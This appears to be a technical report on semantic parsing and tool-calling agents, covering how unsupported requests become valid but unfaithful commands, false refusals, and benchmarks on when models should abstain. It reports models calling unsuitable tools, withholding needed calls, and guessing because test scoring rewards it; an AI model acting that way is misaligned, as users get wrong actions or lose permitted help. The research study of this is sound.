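# Abstaining on requests beyond a system's competence

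## From a sentence to an executed action

Many computer systems take requests in ordinary language and act on them. A traveller types "Cancel my flight to SFO" (the airport code for San Francisco) and a booking system cancels the reservation. Software cannot run an English sentence, so a component called the parser first translates the request into a command, which is a structured expression that software accepts. Researchers call this step semantic parsing. A second component, the executor, carries out the command. Such systems date from the 1960s. In the AI agents of 2026, a large language model does the translating.

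Users also make requests that such systems cannot carry out. The parser may still produce a valid command, which the executor then runs, so a traveller who wanted a different seat can end up on a different flight. The system can instead abstain, which means withholding the command and telling the user so by refusing, asking a question or handing the request to a person.

### The parser and the executor

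*Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) gives the standard account of how the parts fit together. A person makes a request in some context, such as a calendar or a database. The parser maps the request to a logical form, the older term for what this report calls a command. The executor runs the logical form in that context to produce an answer or an action. The logical form for "What is the largest prime less than 10?" is max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), and running it yields 7. The logical form for "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow" is a call to the calendar's programming interface, and running it removes the meetings.

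Commands can be written in many languages, and *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (2022) lists parsers that produce database queries, Python programs and instructions for Bash, the command line of Unix systems. Damonte, Chung and Goel (2019), in *Practical Semantic Parsing for Spoken Language Understanding*, used one framework both to answer questions and to handle spoken requests to a commercial voice assistant. These systems all separate the parser from the executor. In Liang's scheme, the executor deals only with what the command expresses, whatever words the user chose, so engineers can improve either part without changing the other. According to *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018), most published work also assumes that the executor is deterministic, meaning that the same command on the same data always gives the same result. The parser has to settle any doubt about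 what the user meant because no later step does so.

A command rarely carries the whole meaning of a sentence, and usually it does not need to. Liang gives the example "I'm in Boston and would like to go to Portland", which a flight system can reduce to three conditions: a flight, from Boston, to Portland. The command omits the traveller's current location and the polite phrasing, but the search still works. A gap between sentence and command is therefore not in itself evidence of a mistake, but it is a mistake when the command omits what the user wanted.

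### An airline system that cannot change seats

Ferguson, Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Domain Adjacent Instances for Semantic Parsers*, describe an imaginary air-travel system in which exactly this happens. The system supports five actions, each with a name that the executor recognises:

- `buyTicket`, for "Buy ticket LGA to SFO on 3/12"
- `flightStatus`, for "What's the status of my SF flight?"
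- `switchFlight`, for "Change it to the 8am SFO flight"
- `cancelFlight`, for "Cancel my flight to SFO"
- `awardTravel`, for "I want to fly to SFO with miles"

These actions, with the objects and parameters they take (flights, airports, dates), make up the system's schema, which is everything a command can express. The system's competence is the set of requests whose meaning the schema can express and that the system can carry out.

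Now suppose a user types "Change my seat to 23A". The schema has no action for seats, so the parser cannot write a command that means what the user asked. If it writes one anyway, it will most likely choose a similar action, and Ferguson and colleagues suggest `switchFlight`. The result is a misparse, a valid command that the executor can run but with a different meaning from the user's request. Parsers also misparse requests within their competence, for instance by picking the 8pm flight when the user asked for the 8am one. A better parser would avoid that mistake, but no parser can translate the seat request correctly with this schema.

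The seat change is a domain-adjacent request, meaning that it is on the system's subject but the system's schema cannot express it. Requests to upgrade with miles or to find out a flight's arrival gate are also domain-adjacent. Requests on a different subject, such as "Transfer $200 to checking" or "Add a timer for 3 minutes", are out-of-domain. Ferguson and colleagues expect most unsupported requests to be domain-adjacent, since people generally understand what a system is for but are unlikely to know exactly what it can do.

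### Three other forms of the same chain

Voice assistants use the same arrangement under other names. Outside developers extend Amazon's assistant Alexa with small applications called skills. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* tells them to define a list of intents, each standing for an action, and slots, which are the arguments an intent takes. If a user asks to "plan a trip from Seattle to Portland on Friday", Alexa sends the skill the intent `PlanMyTrip` with `fromCity` set to Seattle, `toCity` set to Portland and `travelDate` set to the coming Friday's date. The skill's code is the executor, and the schema is the developer's list of intents and slots, which can include up to 250 intents.

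In text-to-SQL the command is a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, and the database software is the executor. Suppose an airline keeps a table `flights` with columns for origin and destination. The question "How many flights go from Boston to Portland?" becomes:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM flights WHERE origin = 'Boston' AND destination = 'Portland'`

A query can only retrieve data that the schema's tables and columns cover. If none of them records seat assignments, no query can show who is sitting in 23A, though many queries about flights and passengers will run without an error.

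The most important form in 2026 is the tool call. A developer gives a language model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of parameters, and the model can answer a request by naming a tool and filling in its parameters. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the request "what is the weather in Paris?" leads to a call to `get_weather` with `location` set to Paris. The model only emits a structured request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software around the model, called the harness, extracts the tool's name and arguments and has the operation run. The model never receives the code behind the developer's tool, only the description and whatever result comes back. The model is a parser, but it works in a loop, so each result returns to it and it may then make another call. An odd result can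 help the model detect a mistake, but only after the action has happened.

Voice assistants have also been moving to this design. Amazon says the rebuilt Alexa uses language models that call outside services, several in a row when needed.

The imaginary airline of 2018 closely resembles one in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for customer-service agents. There, a language model is in charge of the airline's bookings. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the model's fourteen tools, which include tools to book and cancel a reservation and to change its flights, passengers or baggage. None changes a seat, and the reservation record that Barres and colleagues describe has no field for one. Yet one of their simulated customers is instructed to want "aisle and a middle seat together". The nearest tool for a customer who already holds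 a booking is `update_reservation_flights`. According to its definition in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), it takes a reservation number, one of three cabin classes and a list of flights with their dates, but no seat number.

### What reaches the executor

*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces one such call from a conversation that had gone correctly until then. A customer wanted to bring a return journey forward to 27 May, the agent listed the changes and the price, and the customer agreed. The model then called `update_reservation_flights` with the reservation number OBUT9V, the economy cabin, the flight numbers and dates, and a payment method. Nothing else from the conversation went to the booking software. If the customer had also asked for a window seat and the model had produced the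 same call, the software would have made the same change.

The executor cannot catch a misparse because different requests can produce the same command, and the command alone does not show which request it came from. In its error analysis, *Neural Semantic Parsing with Anonymization for Command Understanding in General-Purpose Service Robots* (2019) reports that a parser for household robots produced the same command to go to a room for "Bring an umbrella", "Navigate to the hallway" and "Do this then that", the last of which does not name an action.

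Executors do make some checks. A booking system can reject a flight number that does not exist, and OpenAI offers a strict mode that ensures a call has the parameters and types in the tool's definition. Even these checks can be less thorough than one would expect. In Barres and colleagues' tests, the airline's rules forbid changes to basic economy flights, but they include a warning to the agent that the booking interface does not enforce this. An interface with stricter checks would help with forbidden changes, but it would do little for the traveller who wanted seat 23A, because switching an ordinary economy booking to a real flight with free places breaks no rule. The fault is a mismatch between the command and the sentence, so it can be found only by something that has both: the parser itself, a separate check that receives the request along with the command, or the user, if the software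 shows the command before running it.

### Abstention and its two errors

A system that can abstain can go wrong in two directions. It commits a false acceptance when it executes a command that it should have withheld, and a false refusal when it abstains on a request that it could have carried out correctly. In the air-travel system the possibilities look like this:

| Request | Command the parser proposes | What the system does | Outcome |
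|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my flight to SFO" | `cancelFlight`, right booking | Runs it | Correct action |
| "Cancel my flight to SFO" | `cancelFlight`, right booking | Abstains | False refusal |
| "Change it to the 8am SFO flight" | `switchFlight`, to the 8pm flight | Runs it | False acceptance of a misparse |
| "Change my seat to 23A" | `switchFlight`, to another flight | Runs it | False acceptance of a misparse |
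| "Change my seat to 23A" | `switchFlight`, to another flight | Abstains | Correct abstention |

The table omits the case where the system abstains on the 8am request after the parser has produced a command for the 8pm flight. The request was within the system's competence, but running that command would not have helped anyone. Ferguson and colleagues similarly point out that wrongly rejecting a request does more damage if the parser would have got it right.

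False refusals seem harmless and are easy to overlook. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models call tools, includes an example in which a customer asks for the status of a flight and gives a name, an airline and a ticket number. The model did not call its flight-status tool, even though the tool took exactly those three details.

To abstain at all, a system needs an output that means "none of these". The parser as Ferguson and colleagues define it does not have one: it is a function from sentences to logical forms, and every logical form belongs to the schema. For their experiment on detecting domain-adjacent requests they therefore added an empty parse and scored it as the right answer for anything the schema could not express. Amazon made a similar addition in July 2018. Alexa tries to match everything a user says to one of a skill's intents, as Jeffress (2018),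 in *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests*, explained to developers, so an unsuitable request could land on an intent and draw an unexpected response. The new `FallbackIntent` gave such requests somewhere else to go. (Jeffress calls all of them "out-of-domain", a looser use of the term that takes in the domain-adjacent ones too.)

Language models can decline in plain prose if the developer allows it. Under OpenAI's default setting, a model may call no tool, one tool or several, but under the "required" setting it must call at least one, even if none fits. Some developers also write the option to decline into the prompt. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that instructs the model to say so if none of the functions can be used.

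The central problem is getting a system to answer "none of these" when it should, which is harder than adding that output. The seat change has to trigger it and the flight change must not, although the two requests may differ by a single word. Having the option is not enough to ensure this. In the tests of *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, was free to call a tool or not. It withheld the call in 56 of 300 cases that needed one and made a call in 90 of 300 cases that did not.

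## Which requests lie beyond a system's competence

Whether a system should have abstained depends on whether it could have done what the user asked. Ferguson and colleagues define this using an imaginary parser that never makes a mistake, which they call an oracle. Let L be all the sentences of a language and Y all the commands that a schema allows. Given a sentence, the oracle returns the command in Y that has the same meaning, if there is one. The sentences that have such a command form the set Φ, and every other sentence in L is unsupported. For the imaginary airline, "Cancel my flight to SFO" is in Φ because `cancelFlight`, with the right booking, has the same meaning. "Change my seat to 23A" is unsupported because no command in Y means that.

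The second condition for competence, being able to carry out the command, adds little for a booking system with five actions, since its developers are unlikely to list an action that does not work. It matters much more for an agent with a web browser.

### The schema sets the boundary

Most parsers learn from example sentences, but whether a request is supported depends on the actions the system offers, not on those examples. "Scrap my San Francisco trip" is supported even if some of its words never appeared in the parser's training examples. The seat change is unsupported no matter how many similar sentences about changing flights those examples included. If the airline adds a `changeSeat` action, the seat change becomes supported immediately, even if the parser keeps getting it wrong for weeks.

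In their experiment, Ferguson and colleagues took an existing collection of queries in eight subject areas and removed some of the properties from each schema. For example, they removed preparation time from the recipes schema, so the query "show me recipes with longer preparation times than rice pudding" became unsupported, though its wording had not changed. They also deleted the training examples that used the missing properties, so the unsupported queries in their data were also unfamiliar. Unsupported queries are often unfamiliar in practice, which makes unfamiliarity a useful warning sign, but a query can be one without being the other.

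Φ only distinguishes supported requests from unsupported ones. Unsupported requests are either domain-adjacent or out-of-domain, depending on their topic, but the boundary between the two is vague. For an airline's system, "Book me a hotel near SFO" could count as either. The classification of such cases matters little, because the system should not execute a command for either type. The distinction is still useful because domain-adjacent requests resemble supported ones and are harder to detect.

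A request can be domain-adjacent because it needs data the schema lacks or an operation the system cannot perform. *SCARE* (2025), a set of tests for systems that answer questions from hospital records, includes both kinds. Some of its questions refer to plausible database columns that do not exist, and others call for work that SQL cannot do, such as predictive modelling. It also includes small talk ("Did you grab coffee before rounds today?"), which is out-of-domain. Three people who knew SQL independently checked whether each question fitted its category, and their pairwise agreement, corrected for chance, was between 85.8% and 90.9%. Confirming a proposed label is easier than choosing one, but the result suggests that people who know a schema can largely agree on which questions fall outside it.

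### Why users cross the boundary

Users are rarely in that position, because they do not see the schema. Researchers have discussed this difficulty since the 1960s under the name "habitability".

*A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* (Watt, 1965) considers programs that accept only a small portion of English. It compares their user to an American archaeologist talking to a French colleague who knows a little English. The American tries a simple sentence about the Maya, and when it works, he tries a similar but slightly harder one. Sooner or later he goes too far, because all his sentences are ordinary English to him and nothing marks the limit of what his colleague understands. The Frenchman takes more care because he knows he is using a foreign language. For the same reason, Watt thought that people would find it easier to stay within a programming language than within a fragment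 of their own language, although he knew of no experiment that had tested this. *Habitability* (Watt, 1968) later defined a habitable language as one whose users can express themselves without straying into sentences it does not allow.

Watt was thinking mainly of wording. In *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers*, Hone and Baber (2001) distinguish this from semantic habitability, their term for the match between the meanings users want to express and those the system accepts. In their example of telephone banking, customers may well not expect to order a pizza, but they can still ask for an account service that the system doesn't offer. Hone and Baber add that customers may also avoid asking for services that do exist. A log of refusals would not include these missed requests.

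Users can easily confuse the two kinds of limit. Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995), in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, describe a system that could name the capitals of countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but could not handle "bordering the Baltic and Sweden". Rephrasing would have worked in that case. But users also kept rephrasing questions about salaries to systems that held no salary data, because they could not tell from a rejection which kind of limit they had reached. Missing concepts were already a serious problem by 1979. Tennant (1979), in *Experience with the Evaluation of Natural Language Question Answerers*, tested two systems and concluded that they needed to cover more concepts to meet users' needs and expectations.

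Language models accept almost any phrasing, so they have largely solved the problem of wording. But they have not added any actions to the airline's schema, and they may have made its limits harder to see. Androutsopoulos and colleagues reported that users who saw a system process ordinary language tended to assume it also had common sense, and a fluent model probably strengthens that impression. Graphical interfaces avoid this problem because users can act only on what is on the screen, so a web page with no seat button never receives a request for seat 23A.

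Watt proposed predicting where users would stray and extending the language to cover those places. A developer can do the same with a schema by adding the actions that users keep requesting. But if a system can change seats, users may expect it to order a special meal too. Watt recognised that the work would never end if every extension led to as many new oversteps as before, and he hoped that a small number of oversteps would account for most of the trouble.

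The best evidence on what people ask without seeing a schema comes from *EHRSQL*, for which Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) polled 222 staff at Konyang University Hospital in South Korea on what they would ask a voice assistant about patients' records. The researchers collected 1,742 questions and only then matched them to two databases. Some questions asked for information that neither database held, such as a drug's side effects, a patient's next check-up or whether a patient had signed a consent form. After merging similar questions and adding variants, the researchers had 230 templates, of which 56 were unanswerable.

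These unanswerable questions are what Ferguson and colleagues would predict, but the poll is weak evidence of how common they are. It asked for questions about hospital records, so staff would have submitted few on unrelated topics, and they had also seen examples of what to avoid. A count of templates also does not show how often people ask each question. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) attributes the unanswerable questions to mistakes during the poll and describes their variety as limited.

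Live systems provide a better sample. *HINT3* (2020) collected 15 days of queries to three commercial chatbots, which served a mattress retailer, a seller of fitness supplements and an online gaming company. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) reused the data and reports that a large number of the queries were out of scope. "Out of scope" there includes both domain-adjacent and out-of-domain queries, so the claim that most unsupported requests are domain-adjacent remains plausible, but these studies don't measure it.

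### Five other ways a request can go wrong

A request can also go wrong when the schema has a suitable action. One can tell the cases apart by asking what would have to change for the traveller to get what they want.

| Case | Example | What would have to change | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | "Change my seat to 23A" | The schema | Refuse, or hand over to a person |
| Ambiguous | "Cancel my SFO flight", from a traveller with two | The request | Ask which flight |
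| Missing detail | "Buy a ticket from LGA to SFO", with no date | The request | Ask for the date |
| Impossible at present | "Change it to the 8am SFO flight", which is full | The state of the world | Refuse, give the reason and offer another flight |
| Forbidden | "Move my flight to Tuesday", on a ticket that allows no changes | The rules, or an exception to them | Refuse and cite the rule, or hand over |
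| Parser error | "Change it to the 8am SFO flight", parsed as the 8pm | The command | Correct it |

Some requests are ambiguous between a supported meaning and an unsupported one. "Move me forward" might mean an earlier flight or a row nearer the front, and the oracle cannot classify it until someone settles which. Ferguson and colleagues define the oracle as a function of the sentence alone, but it cannot classify "Change it to the 8am SFO flight" without the earlier conversation, which shows what "it" is. The definition works better if it applies to a request in its context, once any ambiguity is resolved. For "Move me forward", the system should ask whether the traveller wants an earlier flight and mention that it cannot change seats.

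A question to the user is useful only if some answer would complete a command the system can carry out. If a traveller types "I'd like to change my seat", a system with no seat action should not reply "Which seat would you like?", because the question implies that the change is possible and delays the refusal by a turn.

It is easy to confuse a missing record in a database with a missing column. *Handling Ontology Gaps in Semantic Parsing* (Bacciu, Damonte and colleagues, 2024) repeats an old example of a missing record. An airline's database lists every flight, so if it has no Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the system can correctly answer that there is none. But if the database has no column for seats, finding no record of a passenger in 23A is not evidence that the seat is free.

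Forbidden and unsupported requests both call for a refusal, but for different reasons. A rule forbids changing a cheap ticket, and if a supervisor waived that rule, the same command would become correct. Changing a seat is unsupported because `switchFlight` cannot do it, even with a supervisor's approval.

Parser errors are the hardest to distinguish from unsupported requests, since both can put a traveller on the wrong flight. After a parser error, it is worth trying again because clearer wording may produce the right command. Rephrasing doesn't help with an unsupported request, so a user told "Please rephrase that" will repeat the experience of the people who asked about salaries.

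### Requests near the boundary

"Put me on the 8am flight and give me seat 23A" is only half supported. No command expresses all of it, so the whole request is outside Φ, though its first half alone would be inside. The sentence does not show whether the traveller would want the 8am flight without that seat. If they would, refusing everything would be unhelpful, but if they would not, changing the flight alone would be a misparse. Watt considered a program that would analyse as much of a sentence as it could and ignore the rest. That is fine for casual conversation, but a booking system should state which half it cannot do and ask before doing the other. It need not ask if the other half is only a lookup.

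Other requests match no single action but can be carried out by combining several. Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang (2020), in *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition*, built a simulated household robot with six basic actions: going to an object, picking it up, opening it, closing it, switching it on or off, and putting it somewhere. Washing was not among them, so when told to "wash the coffee mug", the robot replied that it did not understand. The user could then spell out the steps, such as picking up the mug, putting it in the sink and turning on the tap, and the system learned the phrase for next time.

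A command in this system is a sequence of actions, so the oracle could have written the whole sequence from the start. The request was therefore within the schema, but the parser did not know the steps, so it was right to abstain rather than guess. If the system had accepted only one action per request, the same request would have been unsupported.

Sequences can also have effects that nobody requested. Suppose that `switchFlight` cannot change the departure airport and a traveller types "Make my flight leave from Oakland instead". Running `cancelFlight` and then `buyTicket` would produce a flight from Oakland, perhaps with a cancellation fee and a higher fare. If the purchase failed after the cancellation, the traveller would have no flight. The sequence matches the request only if the traveller accepts those costs and risks, so the system has to ask whether they do.

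Sometimes the nearest supported action is almost what the user wants. The airline has no action for looking up arrival gates, but the reply to `flightStatus` might include the gate, and checking would do no harm. "Upgrade my flight with my miles" is riskier because the closest action, `awardTravel`, books a flight with miles and could leave the traveller with a second ticket. The system should decline the upgrade and offer the new booking as an alternative. If the traveller agrees, that is a new request, which the schema can express.

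How close a command must be depends on what the user cares about, so two people can type the same words and only one be satisfied with the result. The boundary is also less clear than the oracle makes it seem. In practice, the people who label the data act as the oracle, and for some questions, though not the one about seat 23A, they decide where the boundary lies as much as they discover it. Lee and colleagues had four graduate students spend five months writing the correct SQL for the hospital questions. Even for answerable questions, the students had to make many assumptions, such as which column corresponded to which medical event.

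### When almost any action is expressible

The definition is least useful for an agent that has a shell, where it can type any command to a computer's operating system, or a browser, where it can click and type on any website. Its commands include any sequence of keystrokes and clicks, and some sequence of clicks on the airline's website probably changes a seat to 23A. Almost anything a person could do at a computer is then in Φ, and the requests left outside are mostly physical, like "Carry my bag to the gate". Because Φ excludes so little, the decision to abstain depends mostly on the second condition of competence, that the system can carry the command out.

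Part of that condition is permission, which has two senses. An agent may lack the technical means, for instance because its account on the computer cannot write to a folder. The command is easy to express but cannot succeed, so the request is beyond the agent's competence. Or the agent may have the means but not the authority. An agent that has logged in to a traveller's airline account to change a seat can also cancel the trip. If nobody has approved a cancellation, the agent is competent to cancel but prohibited from doing so.

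Knowledge of the target also matters. "Delete my old itineraries" corresponds to a short shell command if the agent knows which files the user means. The oracle hides this problem because it would already know. With five airline actions, it needed little more than perfect English and the booking details. With a shell, it would also need to know everything relevant about the computer and its owner. A real agent can learn some of this by listing and reading files, and it can ask about the rest. Its competence can therefore grow during a task, whereas the airline system's stays fixed until someone edits the schema.

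The ability to verify the result is a weaker requirement. An agent that clicks "Confirm" and sees a blank page may have changed the traveller's seat. If so, it was able to make the change, but it still has no basis for telling the traveller that the change went through. In a task with several steps, verification also affects competence, because an agent that cannot tell whether the first step worked can get the second right only by luck. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a similar list of three reasons for an agent to pause: a missing detail, a state it cannot confirm and a missing authorisation.

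The original definition still works if "schema" means the effects an agent can bring about, not the keys it can press. Suppose the airline's website has no seat map. The browser agent can click anywhere, but no click will change the seat, and the closest match may well be the button for changing the flight. The agent is then in the same position as the 2018 parser, with the website's buttons in place of the list of actions.

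The practical difference is that nobody has written this schema down. It varies between websites and accounts, and it can change during a task. For example, an agent with no program for converting a file may be able to install one. The line between unsupported and impossible requests also becomes less clear. If the airline removes the seat map once check-in closes, one could equally call that a smaller set of actions or a change in the state of the world. A developer could decide in advance that the five-action system should refuse the seat change, but the browser agent has to open the booking and look for a seat map to find out whether it should refuse.

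## Why an unsupported request still produces a valid command

The oracle returns nothing for "Change my seat to 23A". A real parser usually returns a command, because it is designed to find the best match in its schema, and there is always a best match, even if it fits badly.

### Ranking five actions

A parser trained on examples scores each candidate command by how well it suits the sentence and returns the highest-scoring one. Many parsers also turn the scores into probabilities. The usual formula, given by Liang, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for all the candidates.

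The scores below are illustrative. They show what could happen to the seat request in the five-action airline system.

| Action | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `switchFlight` | 2.0 | 7.39 | 93% |
| `cancelFlight` | −1.5 | 0.22 | 3% |
| `flightStatus` | −2 | 0.14 | 2% |
| `buyTicket` | −2 | 0.14 | 2% |
| `awardTravel` | −3 | 0.05 | 1% |

`switchFlight` gets by far the highest probability because the request has nearly the same form as "Change it to the 8am SFO flight". The formula only compares the five actions with one another, so the 93% shows that changing the flight is a much better match than cancelling it, not that the parser has interpreted the request correctly. If all five actions suited the sentence much worse and every score were 10 points lower, each number in the third column would shrink by the same factor, about 22,000, and so would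 their sum, so `switchFlight` would still get 93%.

If a request resembled all five actions equally, each would get about 20%, and a developer could treat that even spread as a warning. The seat change request resembles one action far more than the others, so this warning doesn't appear.

A sixth option, "none of these", makes the overall level of the scores matter. If that option always scores 0, it gets 11% in the example above, and `switchFlight` still ranks first with 83%. If the other scores were all 10 points lower, "none of these" would get more than 99.9%. So the option helps only if unsupported requests produce low scores, and the parser has to learn to give them low scores.

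In the experiment by Ferguson and colleagues, a parser without such an option must have got every unsupported query wrong. A fifth of the test queries were unsupported, and the right output for those was the empty parse. The researchers calculated that a perfect detector of unsupported queries would raise the parser's accuracy by exactly 20 percentage points in each of the eight subject areas (from 62.6% to 82.6% for restaurants, for example).

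### Grammars that could fail to parse

Some older parsers did return nothing for requests like this. They relied on a grammar, a set of rules that each turn a few words into a piece of a command or join pieces together. In the basic scheme Liang describes, a parse counts only if it covers the whole sentence. If an airline's grammar had no rule for the word "seat", the seat request would have no parse, and the system could only report that it did not understand.

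This refusal was useful but accidental. Without a rule for "scrap", the same grammar would reject "Scrap my San Francisco trip", even though the system could cancel the trip. The database system that could not handle "bordering the Baltic and Sweden" had the same weakness.

Researchers loosened the rules to reduce such failures. Liang describes "floating" rules, which can add a piece to a command even when no word in the sentence corresponds to it. With these rules, a parser that knows only the phrase "less than" can still find the right command for "primes smaller than 10". The looser grammar also generates many nonsensical commands, and the parser relies on learned scores to rank them below the sensible ones. But the parser can now also turn "Change my seat to 23A" into `switchFlight`, because the word "seat" no longer blocks the parse. Neural parsers, including language models, write a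 command piece by piece and don't have to account for every word of the request.

*A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* (Allen, Miller and colleagues, 1996) describes a compromise. The system helped users plan train routes by voice. Its speech recogniser got about 30% of words wrong, so a strict grammar would have rejected much of what it received. The parser instead always produced an output, even if that was only a label for a statement with no content. It skipped words it could not interpret, which lowered its confidence in the result. For example, one garbled sentence ended "GO FROM ALBANY TO IS". The parser extracted a request to go from Albany, dropped "to is" and reduced its confidence. That was enough for the system to ask a follow-up question.

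For the seat request, a parser of this kind could have reported that it hadn't used "seat" and "23A". The normalised probabilities in the airline example don't contain that information. Still, Allen and colleagues chose to risk misinterpreting an ambiguous request rather than ask about it, and they relied on users to correct mistakes. That was reasonable for a route that the user could see on a screen and change.

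### Training only on requests with an answer

A parser can learn when to return "none of these" only if its training examples include cases where that is the right answer. Most training sets for semantic parsing lack such cases because they pair every sentence with a correct command. Bacciu and colleagues describe this as a closed-world assumption because the training data imply that every request has a command in the schema, so the parser learns to choose among commands but not to reject them all.

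A parser that turned factual questions into database queries showed how an unsupported request can still produce a valid command. It was trained without any symbol for cause of death and then asked, "did Chistopher [sic] Columbus die from Covid before 2020?" The parser wrote a query that used the date of death instead. The query ran and gave a wrong answer. Columbus did die before 2020, so a query that checked only the date would return "yes".

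Bacciu and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding unanswerable questions to the training set. They trained the parser to produce a special reject symbol for questions that needed certain missing concepts, then tested it on questions that needed different missing concepts. In preliminary experiments, the parser rejected none of them. They concluded that it had memorised the particular questions marked for rejection and had not learned what those questions had in common.

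This was one fairly small model, and it had access to its schema only through training. A language model that calls tools is in a better position because it receives a description of each tool along with the request. It can in principle compare the two, even for a tool it has never encountered.

### Valid commands and faithful commands

A command is valid if it follows the schema's rules, so the executor can run it, and faithful if it means what the user asked. A misparse is valid but not faithful, and software can check validity much more easily than faithfulness. Bacciu and colleagues note that outputs that cannot run are trivial to detect, whereas even experienced annotators can struggle to spot a wrong query that runs. One reason is that schemas can be too large for one person to know. Wikidata, a public database of facts, has more than 10,000 properties.

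Developers have put much of their effort into making commands valid. Liang's parsers used type rules to exclude commands such as a search for people whose birthplace is the number 4. The current equivalent for language models is a constraint on the output format, which software can enforce by blocking, at each step, any continuation that would break the format. The model must then choose from what remains, much as the airline's parser must choose from five actions.

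OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* promises developers that a response will follow their schema, with no missing fields and no values outside the permitted list. It also warns that the model "will always try to adhere to the provided schema" and may therefore produce made-up content when the input is unrelated to that schema.

Suppose the airline's developers require a field called `action` and permit only the names of the five actions. Without that constraint, the model might have responded to the seat request with `changeSeat`, which the executor would have rejected without harm because no such action exists. The constraint blocks `changeSeat`, so the model may write `switchFlight` instead, an error the executor cannot catch because `switchFlight` is a permitted action.

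The developers can avoid this by permitting a sixth value, such as `none`. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence when the input does not suit the task. Its format also has a separate way for the model to refuse, but that is for requests it declines on safety grounds, which do not apply to a seat change.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests researchers use to grade language models encourage guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being correct therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. For example, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining.

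Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. The nine include SWE-bench, in which a model must fix faulty software and succeeds only if its changes pass automatic checks. Developers use such scores when choosing training data and methods and deciding which models to release, so models can keep guessing even if nobody wants them to.

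A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how this might happen. It reports tests of four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. As a simple safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it found that its answers disagreed. With the safeguard, GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. Most users would probably prefer GPT-5 with the safeguard, but a ranking by accuracy would place it lower. The other three models also lost accuracy and made fewer errors. When the prompt stated how much credit an abstention would earn, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models.

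The experiment tested factual questions rather than requests for actions, and it does not measure how much of the models' guessing comes from the way researchers score them. But it does show that a developer who cares about accuracy rankings has a reason to leave out such a safeguard.

A test for parsers can reduce the problem, but not remove it, by including unsupported requests and giving a point for declining them, as Ferguson and colleagues did with their empty parse. Suppose a parser's best command has a 50% chance of being right and there is a 40% chance that the request is unsupported. Running the command scores 0.5 points on average and abstaining scores 0.4, so running it is the better strategy on this test, even though the command would be wrong half the time. To change this, the test would have to deduct points for wrong commands.

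### When the request fits the tool's parameters

A language model with a list of tools can usually reply in prose instead, but it may still call a tool that cannot do what the user wants. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, published in April 2026, identifies one reason, using the example of a user who asks for a refund when the model has only a tool for transferring money. The details of a refund, such as the amount and the recipient, may be exactly the inputs the transfer tool requires.

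The study calls this match structural alignment. A request and a tool are structurally aligned if each detail in the request can validly fill one of the tool's parameters and no parameter is left over. In the main example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store. The only tool takes a game title and a region, and checks prices for the Nintendo Switch. The title and "Canadian" fit the two parameters, but the tool cannot answer a question about the PlayStation store. By this definition, the seat request is not aligned with `switchFlight`, because 23A is not a flight.

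Earlier tests of whether models reject irrelevant tools mostly paired requests with tools at random. A request about a video game might come with a tool for converting currencies, and few of its details would fit. To separate a tool's purpose from its parameters, the researchers built a test set called SABEval:

1. They took tools from two existing collections and turned each into a template by replacing the thing it dealt with by a blank. A tool about basketball players, for example, could become a tool about any kind of athlete.
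2. They filled in the blanks to make groups of sibling tools that had identical parameters but different purposes, so that no tool could answer a request meant for another.
3. They used the language model GPT-4o to write requests for each tool, with a value for every parameter.
4. They paired each request with a sibling of the right tool.

The result was 5,050 cases from 101 templates. The model never had a suitable tool, so any call was a mistake. The researchers also made four extended versions in which the tools had one to four extra parameters and the requests supplied values for them. They counted a call whenever the model's most likely first output was the marker that opens a tool call. On the basic set, they also checked the complete outputs and found that the marker always led to a call to the tool provided.

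They tested five open models. The figures are the percentage of cases in which each model made a wrong call:

| Model | Random tool | Aligned tool | Aligned tool with four more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 40.0 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 34.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 41.9 | 90.4 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12 | 40.7 | 71.5 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00 | 10.5 | 40.0 |

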